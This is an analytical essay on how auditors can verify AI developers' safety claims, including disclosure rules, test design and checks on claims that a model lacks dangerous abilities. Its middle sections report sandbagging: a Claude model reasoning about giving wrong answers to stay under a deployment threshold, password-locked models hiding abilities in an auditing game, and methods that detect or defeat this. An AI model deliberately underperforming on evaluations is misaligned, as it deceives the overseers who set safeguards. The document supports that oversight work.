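The log can leave out work that has no bearing on the developer's claim. *Does preregistration improve the credibility of research findings?* (2020) compares two women who report a positive pregnancy test. One also took a drug test and hid the result, which has no bearing on whether she is pregnant. The other took 100 pregnancy tests and hid 99 negative results, so only her report is misleading. The paper argues that researchers can expose this kind of selection by reporting their results openly, without preregistering their plans. That works for honest researchers,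 but an auditor cannot rely on a dishonest developer to be open about its failures.

With registration, the developer instead commits before testing to which test it will take, with what settings, how many times and with what pass mark. The best-known example is ClinicalTrials.gov, a registry of medical studies that opened in 2000 and now has more than half a million entries. Registration makes Dye's excuse less believable, because a developer that registered a test and then shows no result has to explain why. In the earlier example, if registration reduced the chance that a developer really has nothing to show from 10% to 1%, the share of developers hiding evidence would fall from 24% to 9%. Some doubt would remain, because a test can end without a clear result.

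Registration assumes that the developer has not already run the test. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) raises the objection that researchers in natural language processing can look at the data before registering. Few papers in that field introduce new datasets, so most researchers could do this. A developer could do the same with any public benchmark. The auditor can prevent it by releasing new test material only after the developer has registered.

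Whatever the disclosure rule, developers should have to give the date and model version for each result. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) models agents who privately know how old their information is. When certification is costly, agents with fresh information certify it, while those with stale information stay silent. A developer that has updated its model several times since the last test has a similar reason to leave out the date.

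### When a duty to disclose discourages testing

Requiring developers to disclose their test results can backfire if they can choose not to test. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, found that a seller will forgo testing only if disclosure is mandatory. When disclosure is voluntary, buyers suspect that a silent seller is hiding something, so the seller tests and discloses the results. When the law requires sellers to disclose any test results, a seller that discloses nothing can credibly say it has not tested.

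Polinsky and Shavell (2012) observe that firms do not want to reveal unfavourable information about their products' risks, which regulators partly counter by requiring disclosure. But in their model, firms spend more to learn about those risks when disclosure is voluntary, and society can be better off as a result. *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules* (Dahm, González and Porteiro, 2018) finds a similar trade-off, in which stricter enforcement reduces selective reporting but also leads firms to look for less information.

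These effects do not depend on testing being expensive. Herresthal (2022), in *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, shows that a company may avoid even a free test if the regulator will see the result. The following numbers illustrate her argument. Suppose 80 of 100 models on the market are safe and 20 are unsafe. The regulator wants to keep a model on the market only if it is at least 70% likely to be safe, but 30% is enough for the developer. A further test would give these results:

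| Test result | Safe models | Unsafe models |
|---|---|---|
| Proves the model safe | 48 | 0 |
| Unclear | 32 | 16 |
| Proves the model unsafe | 0 | 4 |

A model with an unclear result is 67% likely to be safe. The regulator would withdraw it, but the developer would want to keep it on the market. So if the regulator sees every result, the developer does best not to test, and all 20 unsafe models stay on the market.

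If developers can test in private, they will run the test and withdraw the four models it proves unsafe. The regulator can work out that the remaining models are 83% likely to be safe, so it leaves them alone. Both sides are better off than with no test.

This depends on a large disagreement between the developer and the regulator. If the developer wanted to be 65% sure of safety, it would run the test even in public. The only effect of private testing would then be to let the developer keep the models with unclear results, against the regulator's wishes.

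Herresthal also finds that partial transparency can be best. In this example, the developer will still test if the regulator sees the results at most about 7% of the time, so the regulator would do best to inspect the records randomly at that rate.

In all these models, the developer decides whether to test. An auditor that can require the test avoids the trade-off. In the example, it would see every result and keep only the 48 AI models that the test proved safe, an outcome it prefers to all the others. A duty to disclose therefore works best for tests that the auditor requires. A lighter duty, such as occasional inspection, may suit extra tests that a developer chooses to run.

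### What can stay confidential

Developers can disclose results to an auditor without publishing them. Publication can help competitors, invite lawsuits or, with some security tests, show attackers what to try. If confidentiality reduced the cost of disclosure from 0.1 to 0.02 in the earlier example, the share of developers staying silent would fall from 20% to 4%. The auditor also has reason to keep the test questions secret, because developers could otherwise train on them.

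However, customers, investors and insurers can't react to what they don't see, and their reactions may deter false claims more than fines do. One compromise is to publish the exact claim, the type of test, the number of runs and the verdict, and keep the questions and detailed results confidential.

An auditor may also gain by keeping some information from the developers. *Sequential Mechanisms for Evidence Acquisition* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2023) studies a principal with one prize to give and several agents, each of which can pay to learn and prove how good a winner it would be. The principal might be an official choosing one AI developer for a government contract. If the official asked ten equally promising developers for evidence at once, each would have a 10% chance of winning, so none would spend more than a tenth of the contract's value on evidence.

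When the developers are alike, the official does better by approaching them one at a time in random order and stopping at the first that proves a value above some threshold. If none does, the best one wins. When they differ, the official should generally approach those with higher costs or worse prospects later, if at all.

The official should not tell a developer its place in the order. Suppose two developers each have a 50% chance of beating the threshold. The first one asked has a 62.5% chance of winning. The second, which the official asks only if the first falls short, has a 75% chance. A developer that is asked without knowing its place has a 66.7% chance. If the evidence costs 65% of the contract's value, a developer that knew it was first would refuse to produce it, but one that did not know its place would agree. The model assumes that the official follows the announced procedure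 and that developers start with no private information about their own quality, which is unlikely for an AI company that has already tested its model.

Lichtig and Mass (2024), in *Optimal Testing in Disclosure Games*, find another reason for an auditor to accept less information. In their model, the auditor runs a limited test of its own, and the developer sees which test the auditor has chosen before deciding whether to disclose. The best test includes some randomness, because the choice of test affects what the developer discloses. An auditor that wanted only to learn as much as possible from its own test would use no randomness.

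None of this justifies keeping the rules themselves secret. Chatbot Arena did not disclose its policy on private testing, so readers of the rankings could not know that some scores were the best of several attempts.

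## Can a claim that a model is unable to do something be verified?

A developer that claims its model lacks a dangerous ability wants the model to fail tests for that ability. OpenAI, for example, claims that GPT-6.2 Sol falls below its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. Models below such thresholds usually need fewer safeguards, so a developer has a reason to make its model fail on purpose.

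Ball and Kattwinkel illustrate the problem with a small example. A principal has one good to give away, and every agent wants it. The principal has a single test, which agents of the first type always pass if they try and agents of the second type always fail. The principal can reserve the good for the first type by giving it to anyone who passes, but cannot reserve it for the second type, because if failure were rewarded, the first type would fail on purpose. Ball and Kattwinkel cite Roger Myerson's example of a piano test, in which a good pianist can play badly but a bad pianist cannot play well.

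### Why a low score proves so little

Suppose a capable model completes a simulated cyberattack 90% of the time and an incapable one 5% of the time. The auditor allows lighter safeguards for any model that fails. An honest developer with an incapable model then gets lighter safeguards 95% of the time. A dishonest developer with a capable model can get them every time by making it fail, which is more often than the honest developer gets them.

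If the auditor treats a pass at least as well as a failure, the developer of a capable model has no reason to make it fail on purpose. But a capable model passes more often than one that lacks the ability, so its developer still does at least as well as an honest developer. However the auditor uses the result, a developer that falsely claims inability does at least as well as one whose claim is true.

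A better-designed test of the same kind does not help, because a model that lacks an ability is the least likely to pass any test of it. All such tests are therefore equally useful, and no more useful than having no test. The same was true of claims of weak safeguards in the earlier example.

This argument assumes that all developers want the same thing. A developer with a capable model might also want to sell the ability. Suppose lighter safeguards are worth 1 to every developer, and permission to sell hacking tools is worth 1.5 to a developer whose model can hack and nothing to the others. If the auditor offers a choice between the two, developers whose models can hack will choose the permission and the others will choose lighter safeguards, so no test is needed. But this works only for abilities with a large legitimate market, and there is no such market for help with making biological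 weapons.

### Taking control of the score

Either of Ball and Kattwinkel's two milder assumptions solves the problem in their example. If agents can hold back only by visibly skipping the test (*observable skipping*), the principal can give the good to agents that take the test and fail, and refuse those that pass or skip. If agents cannot hold back at all (*exogenous scores*), an agent's score depends only on its type and chance. In the cyberattack example, the auditor could then allow lighter safeguards for models that fail, which would include 95% of incapable models and only 10% of capable ones.

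The two assumptions are equally useful to an auditor if some outcome is the worst for every type of developer, because the auditor can impose that outcome on any developer who skips the test. A ban on release would usually work.

Under both assumptions, Blackwell's ranking is again the right way to compare tests, because when a rule rewards failure, liars who cannot fail on purpose without being detected would prefer a test with a lower pass rate.

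An auditor who sees the test settings will notice if the developer held the model back by giving it no tools or very little computing time. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives, can show whether the model failed for lack of ability or because of a safety rule. But the settings will not show whether someone has trained the model to give wrong answers.

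The auditor can do the *elicitation* itself, trying to bring out the model's full ability with better prompts, tools or further training. This moves the test towards exogenous scores, which the developer cannot influence. Suppose the auditor recovers a hidden ability with probability r and never wrongly finds one in an incapable model. A false claim of inability then goes undetected with probability 1 − r, or one time in five if r is 0.8.

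The developer now wants the auditor to search and find nothing. If that counts as a pass, incapable models pass every time and capable ones pass 20% of the time. A developer with a capable model cannot raise that 20%, so the usual theory applies again. If lighter safeguards are worth V to the developer, a loss of V/4 for each lie the auditor uncovers is enough to deter lying. If the auditor uncovered only 20% of lies (r = 0.2), the loss would have to be 4V.

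The ranking of tests also applies here. Suppose a second method recovers 90% of hidden abilities but wrongly finds an ability in 10% of incapable models. An auditor using the first method could match the second's 90% pass rate for honest developers by accepting only 90% of clean results, but would then accept 18% of false claims instead of 10%. The second method cannot replace the first either, because the auditor would have to ignore its findings to avoid failing any honest developers. The choice between them depends on how much harm wrongful findings do.

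When the stakes are high, even a fairly large r may not be enough to justify accepting the claim. Suppose half of the developers that claim inability have capable models. If r is 0.8 and the auditor finds nothing, the chance that the model is capable falls from one-half to one-sixth. Accepting the claim is then worthwhile only if under-protecting a capable model does less than five times as much harm as over-protecting an incapable one. If it does 1,000 times as much harm, r has to be at least 0.999.

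Two independent methods, each with an r of 0.8, would together miss only 4% of false claims. In practice, a model that resists one method may also resist another, and r depends on how the ability was hidden. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) found that purpose-built models could resist elicitation by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. Supervised training on examples, however, quickly recovered the ability.

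### The developer or the model?

The theory treats the developer as the one holding back. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* cites precedents from other industries: diesel cars that switched to a low-emission mode during tests and smartphones that boosted their performance during common benchmarks.

An AI model may also underperform without its developer's knowledge. The same paper describes a test of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 in which the documentation said that a high biology score would prevent deployment. In its written reasoning, the model first planned to give some wrong answers to stay below a 50% threshold. It then considered that the test might really be about honesty, and submitted correct answers. Underperformance can also be accidental. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) warns that a superficial attempt to train away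 a dangerous ability may only hide it.

Elicitation can work in all these cases, but penalties can work only in some. A fine can deter a company from hiding an ability it knows about. If the model underperforms without the company's knowledge, the company is mistaken rather than lying. It then has less reason to obstruct the auditor, although it might still prefer not to learn what the model can do.

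### An auditing game

Taylor and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic, tested how well auditors can detect hidden abilities. A red team of three or four people prepared five models and chose the tasks, which ranged from science questions to hacking challenges. Two of the models, Cedar and Oak, performed worse than they could unless the prompt contained a password, which the red team could use to prove that the models had the hidden abilities. Cedar underperformed on many tasks and Oak only on the hacking challenges. The other three models hid no abilities, but the red team had given two of them harmless quirks that might look suspicious.

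A blue team of similar size had to identify the underperforming models without knowing how many there were. It had a small, trusted model for comparison. The teams first played a trial game with five simpler models. The final game used the same five models in both phases, and the blue team received no feedback between phases.

| Stage | Blue team's methods | Time (person-hours) | Underperforming models caught | Honest models wrongly flagged |
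|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial game | Reading transcripts, prompting | 40 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 3 |
| Final game, phase 1 | The same, plus reading the model's internal activity | 160 | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| Final game, phase 2 | The same, plus training the model | 80 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |

In the first phase of the final game, the blue team classified only one of the five models correctly and concluded that Cedar was the only one fit to deploy. In the second phase it classified two correctly. It caught Cedar and cleared one honest model, but it no longer considered Oak a likely culprit. Random guessing would have classified 2.5 models correctly on average.

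The false alarms show how hard it is for an honest developer to prove that its model can't do something. One of the honest models, Yew, was a copy of the small trusted model, padded to look larger. The blue team expected better performance from a model that size, so it mistook Yew's ordinary errors for deliberate ones. Changing the prompt also misled the team, because some honest models improved more than Cedar did.

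Looking inside the models worked better. The team used *probes*, simple detectors trained to recognise signs of deception in a model's internal activity. In the first phase, the probes correctly pointed to Cedar. But other models' quirks also set off the probes, and the team did not trust the probes enough to rely on them.

The most effective method was to train a model on a single correct example of the task. This fully recovered Cedar's hidden abilities. The team ran out of time before trying it on the hacking challenges, but Taylor and colleagues did so after the game. Oak's score rose by 35 percentage points, which they believe would have been enough to expose it. Training on examples from other tasks worked less well, recovering much of Cedar's ability but almost none of Oak's.

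Training also raised the scores of some honest models. One gained 10 percentage points on the science questions, so the blue team continued to suspect it. At noughts and crosses, most models reached almost 100% after training on one example, because the opponent always played the same way and the example taught them winning moves they could repeat. Training raised Oak's score on the hacking challenges by much more than the 13 points that the password unlocked, so the size of an improvement is not a measure of how much a model was hiding.

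Taylor and colleagues conclude that underperformance may be easier to remove than to detect. Removing it is mostly enough for an auditor setting safeguards. If a little training brings an honest model above the threshold without teaching it the answers, the model was more capable than the developer claimed, and the stronger safeguards are appropriate even though nobody lied. Punishing dishonesty is harder, because a jump in the score is weak evidence of a lie. The auditor should therefore base safeguards on the score after elicitation, but should not base fines on the size of the jump.

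The game doesn't support a precise estimate of r. One blue team examined ten models across the trial and final games, and both underperforming models in the final game came from the same base model. Recovering both is statistically compatible with a true success rate as low as about 22%. Taylor and colleagues also warn that full performance may be easier to elicit from models with a password than from models that underperform for reasons of their own, and that their tasks all had clear right answers. However, a red team that deliberately trains models to fool auditors is a severe test, and Taylor and colleagues think today's models would probably be easier to catch without such training.

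Auditors may have no correct examples for the most difficult or dangerous tasks. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* tests whether training can work without them, using models trained to underperform at mathematics, science and programming. Weaker AI models provided the examples and judged the results. Supervised training on the weak examples followed by reinforcement learning reliably brought out the hidden ability. Reinforcement learning alone almost always led the model to exploit flaws in the judging. The combined method fails if the model can distinguish training from deployment, because it can then do well in training and underperform afterwards. This matters less to an auditor who only wants to measure the ability, provided the auditor can recognise good work during training.

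### Looking for traces in the scores

An auditor with no access to a model's internals could still look for patterns in its answers. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (Dyer, Jarne Ornia et al., 2025) studies when such patterns should exist. In the paper's model, an AI agent performs 50 tasks, each scored from 0 for a safe response to 90 for an extremely dangerous one. The evaluator withdraws the agent if its total score reaches a limit, and otherwise lets it act without supervision for some time. The agent gains from dangerous acts during the evaluation and afterwards, so its best strategy is to hold back just enough to stay below the limit.

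Dyer and colleagues simulated many such agents, along with incapable ones that always chose the least dangerous action. They applied a likelihood-ratio test, which compares how probable a series of scores would be for each kind of agent. With a limit of 500 points, the test distinguished the two almost perfectly. With a limit of 100, it was almost useless once the unsupervised period reached 100 tasks.

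The generous limit lets the agent score points and still survive, but those points reveal its capability. Under the strict limit, it can survive only by behaving almost exactly like an incapable agent. The strict limit also catches many honest agents. Given the paper's score probabilities, an incapable agent would reach 100 points by chance about 55% of the time.

The test works only because this agent loses something by holding back. A developer usually gains nothing from a high score on a dangerous-capability test, so it has no reason to leave such a trace. Dyer and colleagues suggest keeping the agent unaware of how strict the limit is. That might work with a model, but it would be difficult with a company, which often sets the limit itself. They acknowledge that a sophisticated agent could anticipate the test and hide its ability another way.

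*Same Question, Different Lies* proposes a different approach, asking the model the same question in several ways. A model that really doesn't know the answer should get it wrong in the same way each time, while one that is failing on purpose has to choose how to get it wrong each time, and its choices should vary. In the paper's experiments, this method worked where others that use only the model's answers failed.

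Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues, in *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, show how easily such results can mislead. They tested detectors trained to tell deceptive text from honest text. The detectors caught 89% of the sandbagging when the deceptive and honest texts came from different models, but only 2% when both came from the same model. They had learned to recognise which model wrote a text, and almost nothing about deception. A consistency check caught 67% and wrongly flagged 5% of honest cases.

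Suppose those rates held in an audit where one in ten claims of inability was false. Among 1,000 claims, the check would flag 67 of the 100 false ones and 45 of the 900 true ones, so 40% of the flagged claims would be true. The check would be good enough for deciding which claims to investigate further, but a poor basis for fining developers. It might also catch fewer false claims about a model like Cedar, because the red team trained Cedar to imitate a real weaker model, so its mistakes might be consistent too.

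Access to a model's internals does not solve the problem by itself. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained probes to detect lies by four large language models. Seeing one internal layer helped more than seeing many more answers. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, probes with full access reached 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on, but averaged only 0.67 on other kinds. For two of the models, the probes did no better than guessing on the kind of lie closest to sandbagging, in which a model gives a different answer from the one it would give in neutral conditions. More training data often made the probes worse at detecting unfamiliar kinds of lies.

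### The access an inability claim needs

An auditor checking a claim of inability therefore needs more than the ordinary user's access that Brundage and colleagues found most outside evaluators had.

First, the auditor needs a version of the model without refusals or filters (a *helpful-only* model), because otherwise a refusal can look like inability. But this is not enough, since training the models in the auditing game to stop refusing harmful requests recovered none of the hidden abilities.

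The auditor also needs to be able to train the model on examples of the task in question. Charnock and colleagues propose a three-level scale of access, and this kind of training belongs to the middle level, between using a model from outside and having full access to its internals. They match the middle level to what the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls "the state of the art". The code requires "appropriate" access without defining the term. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the highest level might be suitable when a release depends on the results. The evidence from the game is stronger for training than for inspecting the model's internals, so the middle level looks like the minimum for an inability claim.

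Training takes time. The blue team spent 240 person-hours on the final game, about two working weeks for a team of three, but did not get to the test that would probably have exposed Oak. The team had five models to check, and a real audit may have to cover many more abilities in a single model. The European code treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that two outside evaluators had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

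Finally, the auditor has to know that the answers come from the model it is testing. Goyal and colleagues simulated a developer that sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. They used 1,500 small classifiers, much simpler than language models. An auditor that saw only the final answers could do no better than guess which ones the developer had substituted. Access to all the internal layers raised the average score to about 0.69.

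This conflicts with security, because a helpful-only model with further training in a dangerous skill is what a thief would want. Charnock and colleagues therefore suggest keeping the model on the developer's servers or having auditors work on site. But a developer that controls the servers also controls what the auditor sees. When OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the only external investigators worked for six days at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues report that the investigators could not query the main model involved. To verify an inability claim, the auditor would have to supervise the servers during the tests or confirm in some other way which model was answering.

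Even with all this access, the auditor can only establish that a particular amount of effort failed to bring out the ability, so the developer should state that amount in its claim. For example, a developer could claim that its model stays below the threshold after the auditor trains it for ten days on examples of the task. The amount should depend on what users can do with the model. If the developer plans to publish the model's weights, anyone can train it further, so the auditor should try at least as hard as a determined user would.

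## What if nobody knows the pass rates?

The results so far rely on a table of how often each type of developer passes each test. Nobody has such a table for frontier AI. An auditor would have to estimate one from very little data, or use a rule that works without one.

### Where a table could come from

Car insurers can check their screening against customers' later crashes, but auditors rarely get such evidence of a developer's true type. Weak safeguards may go undetected for years because no capable attacker tries them, and by then the developer has replaced the model. There are also few developers to learn from. Suppose an auditor tested six companies and later learned that two had middling safeguards. If one of those two had passed, the 95% exact interval for the middling pass rate, the range of true rates that the result does not rule out, would run from 1% to 99%.

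The alternative is to build models of known type and run the test on them. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that a failed attack means little without such a comparison. Suppose a campaign of attacks succeeds against 90% of unacceptable models and 10% of acceptable ones. A failed campaign then cuts the odds that the model is unacceptable by a factor of nine. If the success rate against acceptable models is 85% instead, failure cuts the odds by a factor of only 1.5. According to Kaur, AI companies routinely build reference models with a known dangerous ability but almost never report how often their tests detect it. The rate for acceptable models is harder to measure, because someone must first establish that a model is acceptable. An auditor who can't measure it can use an upper limit. If the campaign succeeds against at most half of acceptable models,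 its failure cuts the odds by a factor of at least five.

For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models that each hide one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model and listed its guesses. With the best tools, it found the behaviour in about 85% of attempts when the model had learned it from documents describing it. Judging from the overall results, the rate was about 31% when the model had learned it from demonstrations.

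If a model passes whenever the agent fails to find its hidden behaviour, those pass rates are 15% and 69%. The loss needed to deter a developer from hiding the behaviour would then be about 0.2V in the first case and 2.2V in the second, where V is the value of a successful claim. An auditor would not know which kind of model a dishonest developer had. Since all 56 models hide something, the benchmark also cannot measure how often the agent would wrongly flag a model that hides nothing.

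### What 20 trials can show

Suppose an auditor managed to run 20 independent trials of the expert attack (Test A) on middling developers, and they passed 10. The estimated pass rate is 50%, as in the earlier table, but the exact interval runs from 27% to 73%. A loss of V deters middling developers from claiming strong safeguards if the true rate is 50%, but even 2V is too small if the rate is 70%, because the odds of passing are then 7 to 3. Deterring them across the whole interval takes a loss of about 2.7V.

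Strong developers would accept a loss of up to 9V if they passed 90% of the time, but the auditor has to estimate that rate. If they pass 18 of 20 trials, their true rate could be as low as 68%. At that rate, they would stay away if the loss exceeded 2.2V, so the auditor can't be sure that any loss will attract strong developers and deter weak ones.

| Trials per type | Middling pass rate | Strong pass rate | Loss that surely deters middling developers | Loss that strong developers will surely risk |
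|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 27% to 73% | 68% to 99% | At least 2.7V | At most 2.2V |
| 40 | 34% to 66% | 76% to 97% | At least 2.0V | At most 3.2V |
| 100 | 40% to 60% | 82% to 95% | At least 1.5V | At most 4.7V |

"Surely" here allows a 5% chance that one of the two limits is wrong. With 100 trials of each type, a loss of about 2.7 times the auditor's estimate of V also allows for an error in that estimate of a factor of almost 1.8, compared with 3 when the pass rates were known exactly.

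Ranking the tests requires far more precise pass rates. Test A would no longer count as more discerning than the benchmark (Test B) for claims of strong safeguards if weak developers passed it 21% of the time instead of 20%. Measuring that rate to within one percentage point would take about 6,000 trials. A small error does little harm, though. Even if the true rate were 30%, replacing Test B with Test A and the coin toss would raise weak developers' chance of approval only from 60% to 65%. An auditor can therefore use the ranking as a guide without being sure the exact condition holds.

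### Repeated runs on one model

Testing the same model again adds little information, because an attack that gets through once will probably get through again. Kaur points out that an expert who tries a hundred prompts, choosing each based on the last reply, has run only one trial.

Statisticians adjust for this with the *design effect*, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs in each group and ρ is the correlation between runs in the same group. Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the effective sample size. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of flattery in Google's Gemini models, collected 8,830 responses to the same 350 prompts. The correlation was only 0.17, but the responses carried about as much information as 1,716 independent ones. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) ran 15 tasks five times each and found that intervals treating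 every attempt as independent were typically about 1.5 times too narrow.

The correlation can be much higher. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models estimated unfamiliar quantities. The errors in two answers had a correlation of about 0.9 when the answers came from the same model, and about 0.6 even when they came from different models. If 20 runs on one middling developer's model had a correlation of 0.5, they would provide about as much information about middling developers in general as two independent trials.

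More runs on the same few companies therefore cannot make up for having so few. Standard corrections for grouped data need about 50 groups, according to *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models. With 11 to 20 models as the groups, tests designed for a 5% false positive rate have a rate of 8% to 12%.

Correlation also weakens combined tests. If a developer passes one run with probability p, it passes two with probability p² + ρp(1 − p), where ρ is the correlation between the runs. The table shows what happens when the auditor requires two passes on Test A.

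| Correlation between runs | Strong | Middling | Weak | Smallest loss that deters middling developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81% | 25% | 4% | 0.33V |
| 0.5 | 86% | 38% | 12% | 0.60V |
| 0.9 | 89% | 48% | 18% | 0.90V |
| 1 | 90% | 50% | 20% | V |

An auditor that assumed the two runs were independent and set the loss at V/3 would fail to deter middling developers if the runs' results were at all positively correlated. The second run is most useful if it differs from the first, for example if another team does it with other methods.

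A pass rate of 50% is also ambiguous. It could mean that every middling developer passes half the time, or that half of them always pass and the other half always fail. In the second case, a developer that has rehearsed the test may know which half it is in. If it knows it will pass, no penalty for failing will deter it. For the theory to apply, the auditor would have to treat the two halves as separate types.

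### Rules that need only a ceiling

Some rules require much less than a full table of pass rates. Tetenov (2016), in *An economic theory of statistical testing*, considers a company that must pay C for a trial before a regulator will approve its product. If approval is worth B, a company that passes with probability p gains by applying only if pB is greater than C. To keep out every undesirable product, the regulator only has to ensure that none passes with probability above C/B. This is the earlier deterrence condition for a cost that the company pays whether it passes or fails. Tetenov puts the ratio at around 15% for an average Phase III drug trial.

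Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2022), in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, show what happens when the ceiling is too high. A trial costs $10 million, and ineffective drugs pass 5% of the time. If approval is worth $100 million, a company with an ineffective drug expects to lose $5 million by applying. If approval is worth $1 billion, the company expects to gain $40 million. Suppose effective drugs pass 80% of the time and there are 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one. If all their makers apply, 56% of the approved drugs will be ineffective. Cutting the pass rate for ineffective drugs to 0.5% would deter their makers from applying, even with approval worth $1 billion.

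The reward can also grow with the strength of the evidence. Bates and colleagues prove that no ineffective drug is profitable if and only if every reward rule on offer, divided by the cost of the trial, is an *e-value*, a score that is never negative and averages at most 1 for every undesirable type. The regulator does not need to know how common each type is or how often the good ones pass. The rule is safer when companies dislike risk, because they find a bad bet even less attractive, but some with good products may stay out too.

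But the regulator must not underestimate the noise in the evidence. *Truthful and Admissible Principal–Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters* (Ramdas, 2026) gives an example in which a company reports how large an effect its product has and how variable the data will be, and the reward depends on both. If the true effect is 0 and the variance is 2, a company that reports an effect of 1 and a variance of 1 gets back 1.65 times its costs on average. An auditor that treats correlated runs as independent can similarly underestimate the noise. Ramdas constructs rewards that prevent a company from profiting if its product has no effect, whatever the variance, while a company whose product has a real effect still does best to report it truthfully. These results assume that nobody manipulates the data.

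The auditor still needs a way to set the ceiling. In a drug trial, the statistical test sets the pass rate for drugs that do no better than the comparison. An auditor of safeguards can do something similar if the claim being tested is itself a rate. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) gives the example of a claim that an AI system fails on less than 5% of a declared mix of tasks. The auditor draws 400 tasks independently from that mix and approves the system if it fails on 11 or fewer. Any system with a true failure rate of 5% or more then passes at most 2.5% of the time, whoever built it. One with a true failure rate of 2% passes about 89% of the time. Both figures follow from the binomial distribution, so the auditor needs no data on past developers.

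But this claim is narrower than "our safeguards are strong". It covers only the declared mix of tasks, and Kaur notes that a clean result on one mix doesn't rule out any level of harm from another. *New Report*, from the American standards agency NIST, similarly distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider set of questions they represent. Accuracy on the wider set is more uncertain, and two models can differ significantly on the benchmark but not on the wider set.

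An average can also hide a serious weakness. Suppose a system fails on 15% of requests in a category that makes up 1% of its traffic, and on 2% of everything else. In deVadoss's calculations, this system passes the 400-task audit 85% of the time. Testing the small category to the same standard would take 31,200 tasks if the auditor kept sampling from all traffic. For a safeguard against rare but catastrophic misuse, the small category is what matters, so the auditor should sample from it directly and make it a separate claim.

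Tests still can't reliably detect very rare failures. Kaur calculates that if a model produces harmful output once in 1,000 prompts, an auditor needs almost 3,000 independent prompts to reduce the chance of missing the problem to 5%. If the rate is once in 100,000, the auditor needs about 300,000. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520.

### When the evidence is the type

Singh and colleagues go further and treat the entire probability distribution of a developer's evidence as its type. The regulator then only has to specify which distributions are unacceptable, without sorting developers into strong, middling and weak groups or estimating a pass rate for each.

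A provider pays an entry fee C and chooses a licence π from a menu. If its evidence turns out to be z, the licence lets it earn up to π(z), which is never negative and never more than a cap R. The regulator wants the menu to meet two conditions:

- *Obedience*: for every non-compliant distribution P and every licence π, the average reward E_P[π(Z)] is at most C.
- *Feasibility*: for every compliant distribution P, at least one licence has an average reward greater than C.

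If both conditions hold, providers that know their own type and care about their average profit will sort themselves. A menu that meets both conditions exists exactly when the non-compliant distributions form a closed, convex set.

The set of non-compliant distributions must be convex because average rewards are linear. If two distributions each earn at most C from a licence, any mixture of them also earns at most C, so a menu that keeps out both also keeps out every mixture. The set must also be closed. If a menu keeps out every score below 60%, it also keeps out a score of exactly 60%, so the rule must count that score as non-compliant. Conversely, if the set is closed and convex, a flat surface can separate it from any compliant distribution, by a standard theorem in geometry. The regulator can turn each surface into a licence that is profitable for that distribution but not for any non-compliant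 one.

Many ordinary rules fail this test. Suppose a provider must score above 0.6 on each of two tasks. One model scores 0.9 on the first and 0.4 on the second, and another scores 0.4 and 0.9. Neither complies. But a provider that sends each request to one of them at random scores 0.65 on both tasks and complies. No menu can exclude the two models and admit the mixture. If each piece of evidence is one answer to one question, the mixture also looks exactly like a single model that scores 0.65 on both tasks, so a menu that excludes the first two models must exclude that one too.

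A cautious regulator can ban the *convex hull* of the non-compliant distributions, which is the set of all their mixtures. In this example the hull includes mixtures of providers that score 1 on one task and 0.6 on the other, so a provider's two scores must add up to more than 1.6. A provider that scores 0.75 on both tasks would be refused. If compliant scores were spread evenly, the ban would exclude half of the compliant providers. That share rises with the number of tasks. With ten tasks and the same threshold for each, a provider would need an average score above 0.96.

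Singh and colleagues suggest using a weighted average instead, which does give a convex set. But an average threshold of 0.6 would admit both original models, which each average 0.65. That is a poor solution if the two tasks are resisting cyberattack requests and resisting biological weapons requests.

The auditor gives up less if it can base the reward on many answers together. With hundreds of independent answers on each task, it could measure both scores closely, refuse the two uneven models and admit one that scores 0.65 on both. It would still admit the random mixture, which Singh and colleagues regard as a way around the rule because the provider has not improved either model. The mixture is also a worse safeguard than its average suggests. Suppose each score is the share of attacks blocked, and each model always responds the same way to a given attack. An attacker who keeps repeating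 an attack will eventually reach both models, and at least 60% of attacks will get through one of them. An auditor with access to the developer's systems could see that two models were in use and test them separately, but Singh and colleagues assume that the regulator sees only the answers.

The theory held in experiments on small problems. The first experiment prohibited three slightly uneven distributions over three outcomes. A provider that switched among them at random produced an even distribution. A licence was profitable for this provider when the regulator tested only against the three original distributions, but not when the regulator tested against all their mixtures.

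The second experiment used image classifiers that distinguish land birds from water birds. The non-compliant model tended to rely on the background, and the compliant one had been trained to rely on it less. The fee was 15 and the cap was 250. The regulator used the first 300 samples for calibration. After that, the compliant model's licence grew to the cap, while the non-compliant model's never recovered the fee. However, the regulator defined the prohibited set using a model trained in the same way as the non-compliant one, and an auditor of frontier AI would rarely have such a good example of what it was trying to exclude.

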